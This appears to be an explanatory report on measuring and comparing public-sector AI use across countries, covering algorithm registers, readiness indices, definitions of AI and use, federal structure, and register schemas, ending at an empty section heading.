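# Comparing governments' use of AI across countries, and how national policy affects its safety

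## What is being compared, and why governments want to compare it

Public-sector AI means the AI systems that public bodies use to run services, make or support decisions, or do internal work. Governments, international organisations, companies and academics try to compare its use across countries, mostly using registers, surveys and composite indices. A register is a published list of a government's AI systems, algorithms or use cases, where a use case is one application of AI to one task. In a survey, researchers ask governments or their staff questions. A composite index is a single score for each country, calculated by weighting and adding several indicators.

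The registers give the most concrete numbers, but these are hard to interpret. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) counts 3,611 entries in the official US register, which Washington calls an inventory, 1,507 in the Dutch one and 133 in the British one as of mid-2026. The Dutch register has about eleven times as many entries as the British one, but that does not mean the Dutch state uses eleven times as much AI. Dividing by population gives even stranger results, with roughly 84 entries per million people in the Netherlands, 11 in the United States and 2 in Britain.

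Much of the Dutch figure probably reflects a push to report algorithms. The register held 109 entries in December 2022 and 291 in February 2024, according to *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024), an article in Gemeente.nu, a trade outlet for Dutch local government. By April 2026 the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,421. It is very unlikely that the government's use of algorithms grew thirteenfold in those 40 months. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, had tabled several motions about how slowly the register was filling, and ministries promised to enter their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The Dutch and US lists also cover different levels of government. The US inventory is federal, while the Dutch register includes cities, four of which supplied 118 of the 291 entries in early 2024.

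### What governments do with AI

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich democracies, sorts government AI into four activities: internal operations, services to the public, oversight and policymaking. As an example of internal operations, its 2026 survey chapter, *Adopting and governing AI in government*, describes a Korean system that drafts requests for proposals, the documents with which a ministry invites companies to bid. The system also checks the drafts against procurement rules, and the OECD says it cuts preparation time by 70%. In public services, Askur, a chatbot on Iceland's central government portal, handles 90% of the messages that citizens send. For policymaking, British officials have Parlex, which searches what members of parliament have said in debates, questions and committee hearings, so that a department can prepare its minister and adjust a policy before announcing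 it.

Governments also use algorithms in enforcement. When a new care provider registers in the Netherlands, its form goes to the health inspectorate, where a decision tree helps rank new providers by priority. The Dutch Algorithm Register lists this as an "impactful" algorithm in use, but it runs on business rules, and many people would not call it AI.

A list would count each of these four systems as one entry, but their errors are not equally serious. If Parlex misses a speech, a minister is embarrassed, but if the decision tree ranks a bad care provider too low, patients may be harmed. The list would also give one entry to BÄR, a tool Sweden's employment service uses to predict a jobseeker's chances of finding work and to guide decisions about support.

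### Who compares, and for what

Governments like to publicise rankings in which they have risen. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced in *+14 spots in a year* (2025) that the country had risen to 40th of 195 in the Government AI Readiness Index, which the British consultancy Oxford Insights publishes. The ministry also said that Ukraine wants to be in the world's top three for public-sector adoption. A few weeks later Oxford Insights replaced the index because the December version contained incorrect scores. Ukraine is 41st in the corrected edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026). The ministry had also reported a score of 99.63% for the digitalisation of government services, but the corrected tables give Ukraine 80.24 for public-sector adoption and Estonia 99.63. The ministry may have been quoting a narrower component, in which case the two Ukrainian figures need not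 conflict, but a reader of the announcement could not know that.

Companies also have an interest in these comparisons. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026, for which the research firm Public First surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries. ITIF's release was titled *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), although the survey covered only those ten countries. Euronews (2026) then reported that France, Germany and the United Kingdom were "struggling" to put AI into civil servants' hands. According to Public First's *Methodology*, each country's score is based on about 300 people who answered online, and over half of the whole sample worked for local or regional bodies. Google can use a finding that a country lags behind as a sales argument, though its sponsorship does not make the answers wrong.

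Auditors check government algorithm registers for missing systems. Gemeente.nu cited the Dutch Court of Audit's finding that government bodies had dozens of predictive and possibly discriminatory algorithms, and reported that some high-risk ones, including fraud detection tools, were missing from the register. Rights groups want to know which systems are used to assess people, and when another country has a stricter rule, they can call for the same rule at home.

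Researchers compare countries to test general claims. In a much-cited article, the political scientist Giovanni Sartori wrote that to compare is to control, meaning to check an "if … then" statement against as many cases as possible. One country's experience cannot settle a claim such as "if the law requires an impact assessment before deployment, fewer people lose a benefit by mistake." The test also requires accurate numbers.

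### From an idea to a score

Political scientists faced this measurement problem with democracy long before it arose with AI. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes four steps for turning an idea into a number.

1. **A broad idea**, with all the meanings that people attach to it. "How much AI does this government use?" might refer to the number of systems, the share of officials who open one in a working week, the share of decisions that pass through one, or the money spent.
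2. **A precise definition.** The researcher picks one meaning and writes it down: say, the number of separate tasks in national government for which a public body has an AI system in live operation.
3. **An indicator**, which is a procedure for observing what the definition describes. Counting the register entries marked "in use" would be one.
4. **A score**, which is what comes out when the researcher applies the indicator to a particular country.

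A measure is valid when the score captures what the definition describes. Adcock and Collier separate questions of validity from disputes about the definition itself. Their example is Mexico before 2000, when one party had held power for decades. Suppose an index gives it 5 out of 10 for democracy and somebody objects. They may accept the index's definition of democracy but think the indicator measured Mexico incorrectly, or they may think the definition leaves out something essential. The same distinction applies to Britain's 133. A fuller register would answer the criticism that it misses systems that fit the definition, but not the criticism that the number of systems is the wrong thing to measure because a single system can process a million cases.

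Consistently omitting one kind of system distorts a comparison more than random data-entry errors, which roughly cancel out. In a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer about the justice and asylum ministries, the Dutch government explained that publishing an algorithm can sometimes undermine a criminal investigation, and that the body concerned then keeps an internal record and shares only what it safely can. The exception is sensible, but it makes the public count too low in an area where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. Counts may also miss familiar tools. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* relays a suggestion from senior digital officials that older, narrower applications have become so ordinary that nobody thinks to report them, perhaps especially in tax offices. The OECD could not tell how common this is, but if it is common, a state that automated early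 could look like a light user of AI.

An index can also change what it measures while keeping its name. Until 2024, Oxford Insights measured how ready a government was to implement AI in public services. For 2025, it measured how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, which brings in schools, hospitals and the wider economy. With that change, China rose from 23rd to 8th and Ukraine climbed 14 places. The ranks alone cannot show how much of either rise came from changes in the country and how much from the new definition. Iida and colleagues also warn that China's place probably understates its real capabilities, since outsiders see little of what its government deploys. In their tables, China scores 49.02 on public-sector adoption and Bangladesh 82.78, a gap that seems unlikely to reflect how officials in the two countries actually use AI.

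### Making scores mean the same thing

A measure is comparable across countries if the same score means the same thing in each. A measure can be sound within one country and still not be comparable.

One way to lose it is conceptual stretching, a term from Sartori's *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970). A scholar stretches a concept by keeping a narrow word and applying it to a wider set of cases, which blurs its meaning. The honest way to cover more cases is to drop one of the properties that define the concept and choose a more general word, openly giving up detail. Sartori borrowed an example from the study of bureaucracy. "Civil service" presupposes a modern state, "administration" applies more widely but still suggests some bureaucracy, and "staff" fits almost any political order. Even "village" can mislead when stretched, because in India the settlements in question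 may lack the cohesion that the word suggests elsewhere.

The Dutch list is explicitly a register of algorithms, a wider class than AI, so the health inspectorate's decision tree belongs in it. Putting 1,507 Dutch algorithms beside 3,611 American use cases and labelling both "AI" stretches the concept. Sartori's rule was that "concept formation stands prior to quantification". He thought numbers could make confusion worse, since people can go on calculating with them while knowing nothing about the things counted.

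Comparability can also fail when two countries do the same job by different means. Adcock and Collier describe a 1969 study in which Norman Nie, Bingham Powell and Kenneth Prewitt compared political participation in five countries. One of their indicators was party membership, which meant roughly the same thing in four of the countries. American parties do not have members in that sense, so to measure the same thing in the United States, the researchers counted work in election campaigns instead.

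Functional equivalence means that different institutions in two countries do the same job. Lawyers who compare legal systems have built a method on this idea, and its core principle is that institutions with different legal forms are comparable if they fulfil similar functions (Michaels, 2006, *The Functional Method of Comparative Law*). Suppose a table of AI safeguards has a column for "can challenge an automated decision in court". A country where such cases go to an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints, might get a blank, which would be misleading if the ombudsman in practice gets wrong decisions reversed.

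The method has many critics, and Michaels calls it "both the mantra and the bête noire" of the field. Some of its users also rank laws by how well each fulfils its function, which requires separate evidence. Courts and ombudsmen can be compared because both hear complaints, but that does not show how well either fulfils this function. A ministry must obey a court, for example, but can often ignore an ombudsman's recommendation.

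### Readiness, adoption, governance and harm

Asking which country is "ahead" in government AI usually means asking several questions at once, and different countries may lead on different ones.

Readiness means that a state has the policies, computing power, data and skills to use AI. It is a poor guide to adoption, the extent to which public bodies use AI in practice. In the index by Iida and colleagues, the United Kingdom ranks 3rd overall, yet its score of 68.93 on public-sector adoption is slightly below that of Albania, which ranks 85th overall. Estonia ranks 21st overall but scores 99.63 on adoption. The adoption score also includes policies that encourage experiments and digital services in general, so it does not measure AI use alone.

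Adoption figures also have limits. The OECD counts 35 of 36 participating member countries as using AI in at least one area of government, but a country can qualify with a single working chatbot. Germany and the United States did not take part.

Governance means the rules and checks around that use. All 36 countries in the OECD survey have at least one safeguard, but only 14 require a risk assessment before a system goes live, and 11 carry out audits afterwards. A formal requirement is also weak evidence of what officials do in practice. The OECD notes that the bodies in charge of AI in government mostly issue guidance and do less to enforce it.

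Harm covers what happens to people, such as losing a benefit through an error, suffering discrimination or having their data leaked. It depends on governance but also on how much AI a government uses and for what. A country with weak rules and three chatbots may well hurt fewer people than one with excellent rules and a thousand systems that decide on benefits and visas. A fair comparison therefore has to relate the number of people harmed to the number whose cases the systems handle. Hardly any government can supply either figure. Only 10 of the 36 countries report measuring any impact of their AI use cases, and a country counts even if it measures only the money saved. According to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, most governments lack the processes to measure overall results, including potential harms.

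## What counts as AI, as use and as the public sector

Both figures require a list of the systems a government runs, and two careful people can make very different lists for the same government. One may count a benefits calculator as AI, a pilot project as use and a public hospital as part of government, while the other excludes all three.

### AI

Many comparisons start from the OECD's definition of an AI system, revised in 2023. It describes a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output, which may be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or content such as text. The output can affect the physical world or a virtual one. The system's objective may be explicit or implicit, and systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), in which the national audit offices of 12 countries examined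 how prepared their governments are for AI, uses the same wording.

Most of this definition also describes ordinary software. A spreadsheet runs on a machine, serves an objective and produces numbers that influence decisions. The definition distinguishes AI from other software almost entirely by the word "infers", which it doesn't explain.

A benefits calculator with fixed rules can be hard to classify. If the law grants €200 a month per child to any household that earns less than €30,000 a year, the program checks the income, counts the children and multiplies. Programmers wrote down every step, so on a natural reading the program infers nothing and is not AI. However, the OECD lists "knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques that the term typically covers. These include expert systems, in which people write hundreds of rules and a program works out which of them apply to a case.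 A calculator for a complicated benefits law can closely resemble an expert system, and there is no agreed line between the two. A strict reading would therefore exclude nearly all benefits calculators, including some elaborate ones that a generous reading would count as AI.

A regression score is easier to classify in theory than in practice. Imagine that a tax office ranks returns for inspection with this formula:

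risk score = 3 × (late returns) + 5 × (changes of address) + 2 × (years of trading in cash)

If officials chose the weights 3, 5 and 2 in a meeting, the score is another set of fixed rules. If a computer calculated them from 50,000 past inspections, to predict as well as possible which returns contained errors, the score is a regression, which is one of the simplest forms of machine learning and fits the definition. The regression only multiplies and adds when the office uses it, but it seems enough that the system learned beforehand, because the definition allows for systems that do not adapt after deployment. The formula is the same in both cases, and the official who fills in the register may not know where the weights came from, especially if a supplier built the tool years ago.

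An office assistant bundled with purchased software is clearly AI, because it writes text and summarises documents. But the ministry may never have decided to acquire it, because the supplier added it to the word processor in an update. One IT department will report the assistant as a system, another will report each task that staff use it for, and a third will report nothing because it considers the software a word processor. The US inventory handles common commercial software in its own way, which affects its totals.

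Some governments avoid part of this problem by listing algorithms. An algorithm is any defined procedure for getting from an input to an output, so the calculator, the score and the assistant all qualify. The Dutch and British registers both list algorithms, and the British one covers rule-based tools as well as generative AI, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026). Britain's register admits more kinds of software than the United States' does, yet it has only 133 entries, which is far fewer. A narrow definition of AI therefore doesn't explain the low British count.

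A list of algorithms is also more useful than a list of AI systems to somebody who cares about harm, because systems that aren't AI can cause harm too. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple income averaging to raise unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients.

The label "algorithm register" can still mislead. China's is large and mandatory, but Pi and colleagues explain that it covers private companies and organisations that offer services such as chatbots and recommendation engines to the public. Regulators use it to decide what may go on the market. Some local governments also pay firms to register, and Shenzhen offers up to one million yuan per algorithm. Researchers can learn something about China's technology companies from a count of filings, and perhaps about its subsidies, but very little about how Chinese officials use AI.

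### The American change of name

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other material that is not law. The order changes the term but not its legal scope, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (2026). Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, and for now "Super Intelligence" covers whatever a 2021 statute defines as artificial intelligence.

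That statute, available on GovInfo, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The wording closely follows the OECD's 2019 definition. Unlike the OECD's 2023 revision, it does not list content as an output. A chess program from the 1990s could arguably count as Super Intelligence under the order.

The change matters to anyone who measures government AI by searching for keywords in web pages, tenders or job advertisements. For example, an agency might publish 100 documents about AI in the quarter before the order and 100 in the quarter after it, of which 60 use only the new term, 25 use both and 15 use only the old one. A search for the old term would then find 40 documents instead of 100, which would look like a 60% fall in the agency's interest in AI. A search for the new term would find 85, and adding the two results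 would give 125, because it would count 25 documents twice.

Some federal agencies already mix their vocabulary in this way. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a State Department page that presents an initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their descriptions.

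Searches for the new terms also return documents that have nothing to do with AI in government. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so a search for it will find warnings about the future as well as notices about a passport office's chatbot. "SI" is a worse search term because it also stands for the International System of Units, a central subject for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American measurement standards and voluntary standards for AI. Wiley reports that NIST has begun using the new term in its communications.

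The order binds only the federal executive, which also makes it harder to search across levels of government. Giella notes that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has instructed state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Anyone comparing the US federal government with California's or Britain's now has to search for both sets of terms, merge the duplicates and read a sample of the results to see how many are relevant.

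A register should be less affected than a keyword search if agencies report their systems against a written definition. But that definition may also change. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislative language defining "super intelligence", along with possible changes to existing references to AI. If Congress adopted a narrower or wider definition, American totals could change even if no agency started or stopped using a system.

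### Use

A workable definition is that a public body uses an AI system when its staff or a company acting for it runs the system on real work and the output can affect what happens next. This counts as use whether the output settles a case or only advises an official, though the difference is important under laws on automated decisions.

Deployed systems pass this test, and planned systems fail it because nobody runs them yet. Pilots are harder to classify because some affect people and others don't. A tax office might run a new model on this year's returns while its inspectors work as before, then compare the results afterwards, so the model has no effect on any taxpayer. Another office might let its pilot choose which of 50,000 households get a visit from an inspector. The second pilot is clearly use, and it may affect more people than many fully deployed systems do. If a register marks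 both as "pilot", readers can't tell them apart.

Retired systems cause a different distortion, because the total in a register that keeps old entries can never fall. Suppose a government starts with 20 systems, then introduces ten and retires eight every year. After five years it has 30 systems in operation but 70 entries in its register, whereas a country with the same history that deletes retired systems would list 30. Keeping old entries is better for people who want to investigate past decisions, and it does not harm comparisons as long as each entry has a date and a status. Retirement may also be incomplete, since a fraud warning can stay in someone's file for years after the office has switched off the model that produced it.

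Official deployment also differs from what staff do. A register records the systems that a body has adopted, so it omits a caseworker who pastes a citizen's letter into a chatbot on her own phone, though she may well appear in a survey of public servants. A ministry that forbids chatbots could truthfully report no systems while a third of its staff tell a survey that they use AI every week. Deployment sometimes exceeds use, as when a ministry buys 10,000 licences for an assistant and 1,500 people open it in a given month. That ministry's AI use could be counted as one system, 10,000 licences or 1,500 monthly users.

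Any study of safety should consider unofficial use, because nobody has carried out an impact assessment (a written examination of how the system could harm people), and a letter entered into the system may contain someone's medical history. But unofficial use is a different quantity from official deployment, and adding the two gives a number with no clear meaning.

### The unit of counting

Even two governments that agree on what AI is and when it is in use can count different things. A ministry that uses one language model to summarise letters, draft replies and translate documents has one system but three use cases. If a supplier sells the same parking-permit tool to 60 municipalities, a register may show 60 entries for one product. The number of entries then depends partly on how many municipalities a country has. France has about 35,000 and the Netherlands fewer than 350, so a tool that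 every municipality bought would produce about 100 times as many entries in France.

Few governments could say how much they spend on AI, which makes spending hard to use as a unit of comparison, even though a large system usually costs more than a small one. EUROSAI found that fewer than half of the 12 countries it covered reported a clearly defined AI budget. Others put AI spending inside wider digital or departmental budgets, where it is hard to separate. The price of a system is also a poor guide to its importance, because a cheap scoring formula can rank every taxpayer in the country.

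A rate of harm depends on who counts as affected. Suppose a model scores four million tax returns and selects 20,000 for inspection, of which 1,000 turn out to have no errors and were scored wrongly. The rate of wrongful selection is 0.025% if everyone with a score counts as affected, and 5% if only the people selected count. Both figures are correct, so a government could look 200 times safer than another with the same results by choosing the larger denominator. The 5% figure is more useful for judging inspections, but the larger group is needed to find people the model should have selected and didn't. Those missed cases matter if inspection leads to help instead of a penalty.

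AI use can also be counted in decisions. The same model may assess a family four times in a year if the family applies for four benefits, so 400,000 decisions could cover anywhere from 100,000 to 400,000 families.

### The public sector

The System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, precisely defines "general government" and the "public sector". General government is, roughly, the state-controlled bodies that do not get most of their income from sales, such as ministries, municipalities, the army and most state schools. The public sector also includes state-controlled companies, such as a national railway funded by ticket sales. A body's classification depends on who controls it and where its income comes from, regardless of its legal name.

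AI registers seldom follow this definition. They tend to cover the bodies that the ministry in charge can instruct or persuade, which vary a lot between countries. The British register, unlike the Dutch one, covers only central government. Leaving out municipalities is a serious omission in countries where they pay social assistance, allocate housing or investigate child neglect, because errors in these services can do great damage.

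Whether medical software counts as public-sector AI can depend on who owns the hospital. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs its own hospitals, so software that reads X-rays there is federal AI. The same software in a private hospital is outside the public sector. Most Dutch hospitals are private non-profit foundations, although compulsory health insurance pays for most of their work. A researcher who wants to compare medical AI would do better to include all hospitals, regardless of ownership.

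Different levels of government run schools and police in different countries. France's national education ministry employs most of the country's teachers, whereas some 13,000 local districts run American public schools. The Netherlands has a single national police force, and the United States has thousands of separate police departments. A face-recognition system used by police in Amsterdam therefore belongs to the national government, while one used by Chicago's police belongs to the city and would not appear in a federal inventory.

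State-owned firms are part of the public sector under the national accounts, but they often operate like private ones. A state-owned railway that uses AI to predict when its points will fail is doing the same thing as a private railway that does so. Including such firms makes a country with many of them look like a heavy user of government AI, mostly because of maintenance and logistics. It is usually better to leave them out of a study of how officials treat citizens, or at least to show them separately.

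Whether a contractor's AI counts as public-sector use should depend on whose work the contractor is doing. If a company runs a ministry's visa interviews and uses its own software to sort the applicants, they are exposed to AI in a public service even though no public body operates the system. If a count covered only systems owned by ministries, a government could lower its figure by outsourcing. Hosting is different, because a ministry that rents a company's servers is still using its own system. EUROSAI found that all 12 countries relied on outside providers for cloud services.

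Governments have obvious reasons to keep some defence and intelligence systems off public lists, but the exclusion can be narrow or wide. One country may withhold only secret systems, while another leaves out the entire defence ministry, including many harmless systems in its payroll, housing office and clinics. Publishing the number of withheld systems, without describing them, would at least show readers how many are missing.

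### Federal and unitary states

In a federal state, the constitution reserves some powers for states, provinces or cantons, often including schools, policing and much of welfare. The central government usually cannot order them to report their software, so a central list covers the central government's own work, such as tax, customs, immigration and defence. In a unitary state, where all powers formally derive from the centre, a national ministry may run the schools and the police itself, so their systems can go on the central list.

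Suppose a unitary country and a federal country each have 100 government AI systems doing the same jobs. In the unitary country, national bodies run 60 and municipalities run 40. In the federal country, the central government runs 25, the states 45 and the cities 30. If both publish complete lists of their national systems, the unitary country's list will include 60 systems and the federal country's 25. The federal country will appear to use less than half as much AI, and its list will omit many of the systems in classrooms and police stations, where citizens deal with the state most directly.

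EUROSAI's auditors met this problem when comparing Switzerland with other countries. Switzerland is a federal country, so an AI strategy there may apply to the federal administration without being a "national" strategy, and the auditors had to allow for the level of government. Pi and colleagues mention that Canada, another federation, announced its first federal AI register in November 2025. The provinces run most of Canada's hospitals and schools, so even a perfect federal register would contain little about AI use in either.

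Federal structure limits what a central list can contain, but lists also leave things out for other reasons. Britain is formally a unitary state, yet its register covers only central government. Six of the countries in the EUROSAI audit, including Estonia and Israel, have largely centralised administrations in which the auditors' mandate can extend to local authorities, but parts of the audit still concentrated on central bodies. The US inventory is the largest of the three national lists, but it omits the fifty states, so it understates American government AI by an unknown and possibly very large amount.

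A researcher can reasonably compare a federal state with a unitary one in two ways. She can restrict the comparison to jobs that the central government does in both, such as collecting customs duties, or she can choose a service and count the AI systems used in it at every level of government. The second method lets her answer more interesting questions, but it takes far more work, since somebody has to collect the figures from dozens of states and perhaps thousands of cities.

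### One country, three counts

Arvenia is an invented country whose public bodies have 40 systems, including some that are only planned and some that have been switched off. Three organisations want to know how much AI its government uses. All three leave out defence and intelligence, but their other rules about what to count differ.

The finance ministry counts live AI that national bodies run themselves, but excludes office software bundled with other products. A transparency register lists every live algorithm, AI or not, that a national body or a municipality uses or pays a contractor to use. A research institute counts AI at any stage, from planned to retired, across all public bodies, state-owned firms and contractors.

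| Arvenia's systems | Number | Finance ministry | Transparency register | Research institute |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Live AI, national bodies | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bundled office assistants, national bodies | 2 | 0: office software | 2 | 2 |
| Live fixed-rule tools, national bodies | 7 | 0: not AI | 7 | 0: not AI |
| AI pilots, national bodies | 4 | 0: not live | 0: not live | 4 |
| Planned AI, national bodies | 3 | 0: not live | 0: not live | 3 |
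| Retired AI, national bodies | 2 | 0: not live | 0: not live | 2 |
| Live AI, municipalities | 3 | 0: municipal | 3 | 3 |
| Live fixed-rule tools, municipalities | 4 | 0: municipal, not AI | 4 | 0: not AI |
| Live AI, regional hospitals and schools | 4 | 0: regional | 0: regional | 4 |
| Live AI, state-owned railway | 2 | 0: state firm | 0: state firm | 2 |
| Live AI, contractor working for a ministry | 1 | 0: contractor | 1 | 1 |
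| Live AI, defence and intelligence | 2 | 0: defence | 0: defence | 0: defence |
| **Total** | **40** | **6** | **23** | **27** |

The three totals are 6, 23 and 27, and each is correct under its own rules. A neighbouring country with half as many systems, in the same proportions, would report 13 or 14 under the research institute's rules. Compared with the finance ministry's total of 6, the neighbour would seem to use more than twice as much AI, although it has half as much.

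The register's total is close to the institute's mostly by coincidence, since only 12 systems appear in both counts. The other 11 in the register are fixed-rule tools, and the other 15 in the institute's list are pilots, plans, retired systems, and systems in hospitals, schools and the railway. Two real countries could likewise report similar totals for almost entirely different software.

Counting the people affected instead of the systems changes the comparison again. Suppose one of the seven national fixed-rule tools calculates child benefit for 900,000 families a year, while the finance ministry's six AI systems together handle 60,000 cases. By that measure, the calculator would be the most important entry on the transparency register, but it isn't on the other two lists.

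A researcher with the full table could count Arvenia's systems again under any of these rules, or compare Arvenia with another country on the six systems that all three rules include. Doing the same for real countries requires registers that record each system's technique, stage, responsible body and number of people affected.

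## What public AI registers show and leave out

Most public AI registers name the responsible body and give each system's stage, but few give much more detail. In the broadest comparison of registers, Das and Guha searched in June and July 2026 for lists covering a whole country or several countries, excluding those of single cities and agencies. They collected 8,368 records about AI in 72 countries. One system can appear on more than one list, so the number of records is not the number of systems.

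They describe their material as 17 country-specific and transnational sources, but their statistics on schemas compare only 14 national lists and two international collections. They found 17 national lists but set aside those of Australia, China and India, whose data they could not download. One international collection is Public Sector Tech Watch, the European Commission's catalogue of government technology projects. The other merges records from the US Agency for International Development and the Policy Innovation Lab.

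A schema is the set of fields in a register that public bodies are asked to fill in. To compare schemas, Das and Guha mapped each register's fields onto 23 common ones. They merged "human review required" and "human involved in the final decision", for example, into one field on human involvement. There would be little to compare without some merging, but it hides differences that matter to the people affected, such as whether an official decides every case or only reviews a sample of refusals once a month, which is a weaker safeguard.

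### What registers ask for, and what they get

All 16 sources give a system's name and the responsible organisation, 15 give the type of technology, and 14 give a description and the stage the system has reached. Fields that would help people challenge a system are much rarer. Only the US inventory has a field for appeals. The Dutch and US lists have fields for risks, the French and Dutch lists for the legal basis, and the French and US lists for external evaluation.

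Britain probably belongs among the countries that ask about risks. Pi and colleagues found impact assessments and risk-mitigation measures in British records, and the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) also reports that these records set out risks. Das and Guha may have classified the British fields differently or worked from a shorter version of the data. Counting Britain would still bring the total to only three of the 16 sources.

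Das and Guha measured how alike two schemas are using Jaccard similarity, the number of fields two registers share divided by the number of different fields across both. Suppose one register asks for name, body, stage and technology, and another asks for name, body, stage, legal basis and risks. They share three fields and use six different fields between them, so their similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. Scores range from 0 for schemas with no fields in common to 1 for identical schemas.

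The average score across the 120 possible pairs was 0.53, about the same as for the pair in the example. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.85, with Chile and Colombia the most alike. A pair can score low simply because one schema is short. Argentina's schema has five fields and the US schema has 21, so even if the US schema included all five Argentine fields, the pair would score only 5/21, or 0.24.

Das and Guha found no clear evidence that governments setting up registers at about the same time copied from each other. Pairs of registers launched within two years of each other were slightly more alike than other pairs (0.540 against 0.504). But when the researchers shuffled the launch dates at random, a gap at least that large appeared about 18% of the time, so it could easily be chance. They also found no clear regional groups.

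Registers also leave out information when agencies leave fields blank. Average completion ranged from 54.9% in the US inventory to 100% in those of Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore. But the US inventory has 21 fields, so an average US record has roughly 11 or 12 filled in, more than twice as many as a complete Argentine record. The average doesn't show which fields are blank, and those that US agencies often skip include the one on appeals.

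Das and Guha divide the visibility of government AI into four layers. Institutional scope determines which bodies and systems enter the register. Schema affordances are what the fields allow a body to report, and reporting realisation is how much of that the body fills in. The public representation is the resulting picture of government AI that a reader gets.

A woman who wants to appeal against a score that a welfare office's software gave her will find nothing useful in the register if it doesn't cover welfare offices, if its schema has no field for appeals, or if the office left that field blank. These failures look the same to her but need different remedies. Extending the register to welfare offices may require a new law, while getting the office to fill in the blank field may take only an email.

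Registers also include systems at different stages, which affects comparisons of their totals. Of the records with a known stage, 49.5% describe operational systems, but the share is 91% in the Dutch register and 97.5% in Mexico's. In Colombia, 65.5% of entries are still in development, as are 44.6% in the United States and 44% in Canada. The US inventory has 2.4 times as many entries as the Dutch register. Excluding systems in development leaves about 2,000 American entries, some of them pilots or retired systems, compared with about 1,370 operational Dutch ones, a ratio below 1.5.

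Some totals depend heavily on one organisation. NASA supplies 14.6% of the US entries. Singapore's list is a portfolio of technologies on offer, and nearly half of its records come from the National University of Singapore, so it is weak evidence of what Singapore's officials use.

### Two lists of one country

Das and Guha could compare a national list with an international one for seven countries. Their program compared titles, organisations, web addresses, dates and descriptions, and found 490 possible matches. They checked these by hand and confirmed 81. The table shows the four countries that Public Sector Tech Watch also covers. The Jaccard figures now compare systems instead of fields. The figures in the last column come from applying a standard formula to Das and Guha's counts.

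| Country | National list | Tech Watch | In both | Jaccard overlap | Capture-recapture estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 0.245 | 242 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 0.093 | 565 |
| Britain | 133 | 135 | 6 | 0.023 | 2,993 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 0.005 | 28,131 |

The two British lists are almost the same length, but only six entries match. A study of British government AI based on one list would therefore cover an almost completely different set of systems from a study based on the other.

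It is tempting to use the overlap to estimate how many systems both lists miss. Biologists do this with fish. They net 100, mark them, put them back, and net 80 a few days later. If 20 of the 80 have marks, a quarter of the second catch was also in the first, so the first 100 were presumably about a quarter of all the fish in the pond. That gives 400, and the general formula is:

N = (list 1 × list 2) / number in both

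The formula gives about 242 systems for Norway (179 × 65 / 48). That seems believable, but the Dutch estimate is 116 times as large, and the Netherlands has only about three times as many people. The formula gives no estimate for Mexico because the national list and the other international collection share no records, which means dividing by zero.

AI lists meet none of the three conditions under which the formula works for fish: the population stays the same between the two catches, being caught once does not change a fish's chances of being caught again, and the biologist recognises every mark.

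The Dutch register and Tech Watch cover different kinds of systems. The Dutch register includes algorithms with fixed rules, and most of its entries are operational systems. From Tech Watch, Das and Guha took only records with AI as the main technology, and 40.9% of these, across all countries, were pilots. Few systems therefore appear in both sources, and because the formula estimates the total number of systems from this overlap, its estimate is too high.

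Missed matches also raise the estimate. Das and Guha rejected ambiguous pairs and warn that differences in language or naming may have hidden real matches. With only nine Dutch matches, finding one more would cut the estimate from 28,131 to 25,318. That drop of about 2,800 is nearly twice the number of entries in the Dutch register. In Norway, one more match would lower the estimate by only five systems.

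Norway's figure is more stable but could easily be too low. Almost three-quarters of Tech Watch's Norwegian records also appear on Norway's own list. If the compilers of one list took cases from the other, the overlap would be large no matter how many systems were missing from both. Well-known systems would also increase the overlap, because they are more likely to appear on every list. The Dutch errors run in the opposite direction, so the estimates are not reliable even for ranking the countries.

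The Dutch estimate of 28,131 systems looks much too high. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 national government bodies which AI systems they were using or had used, and they named 433 (*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, 2024). For the estimate to be right, local government would have to supply nearly all the rest, or about 80 systems per municipality. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a municipality that was among the first to adopt a register, and its register listed 20. The comparison is rough because the auditor counted only AI, while the registers also include simpler algorithms, but tens of thousands of systems still seems implausible.

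### What an audit finds that a register misses

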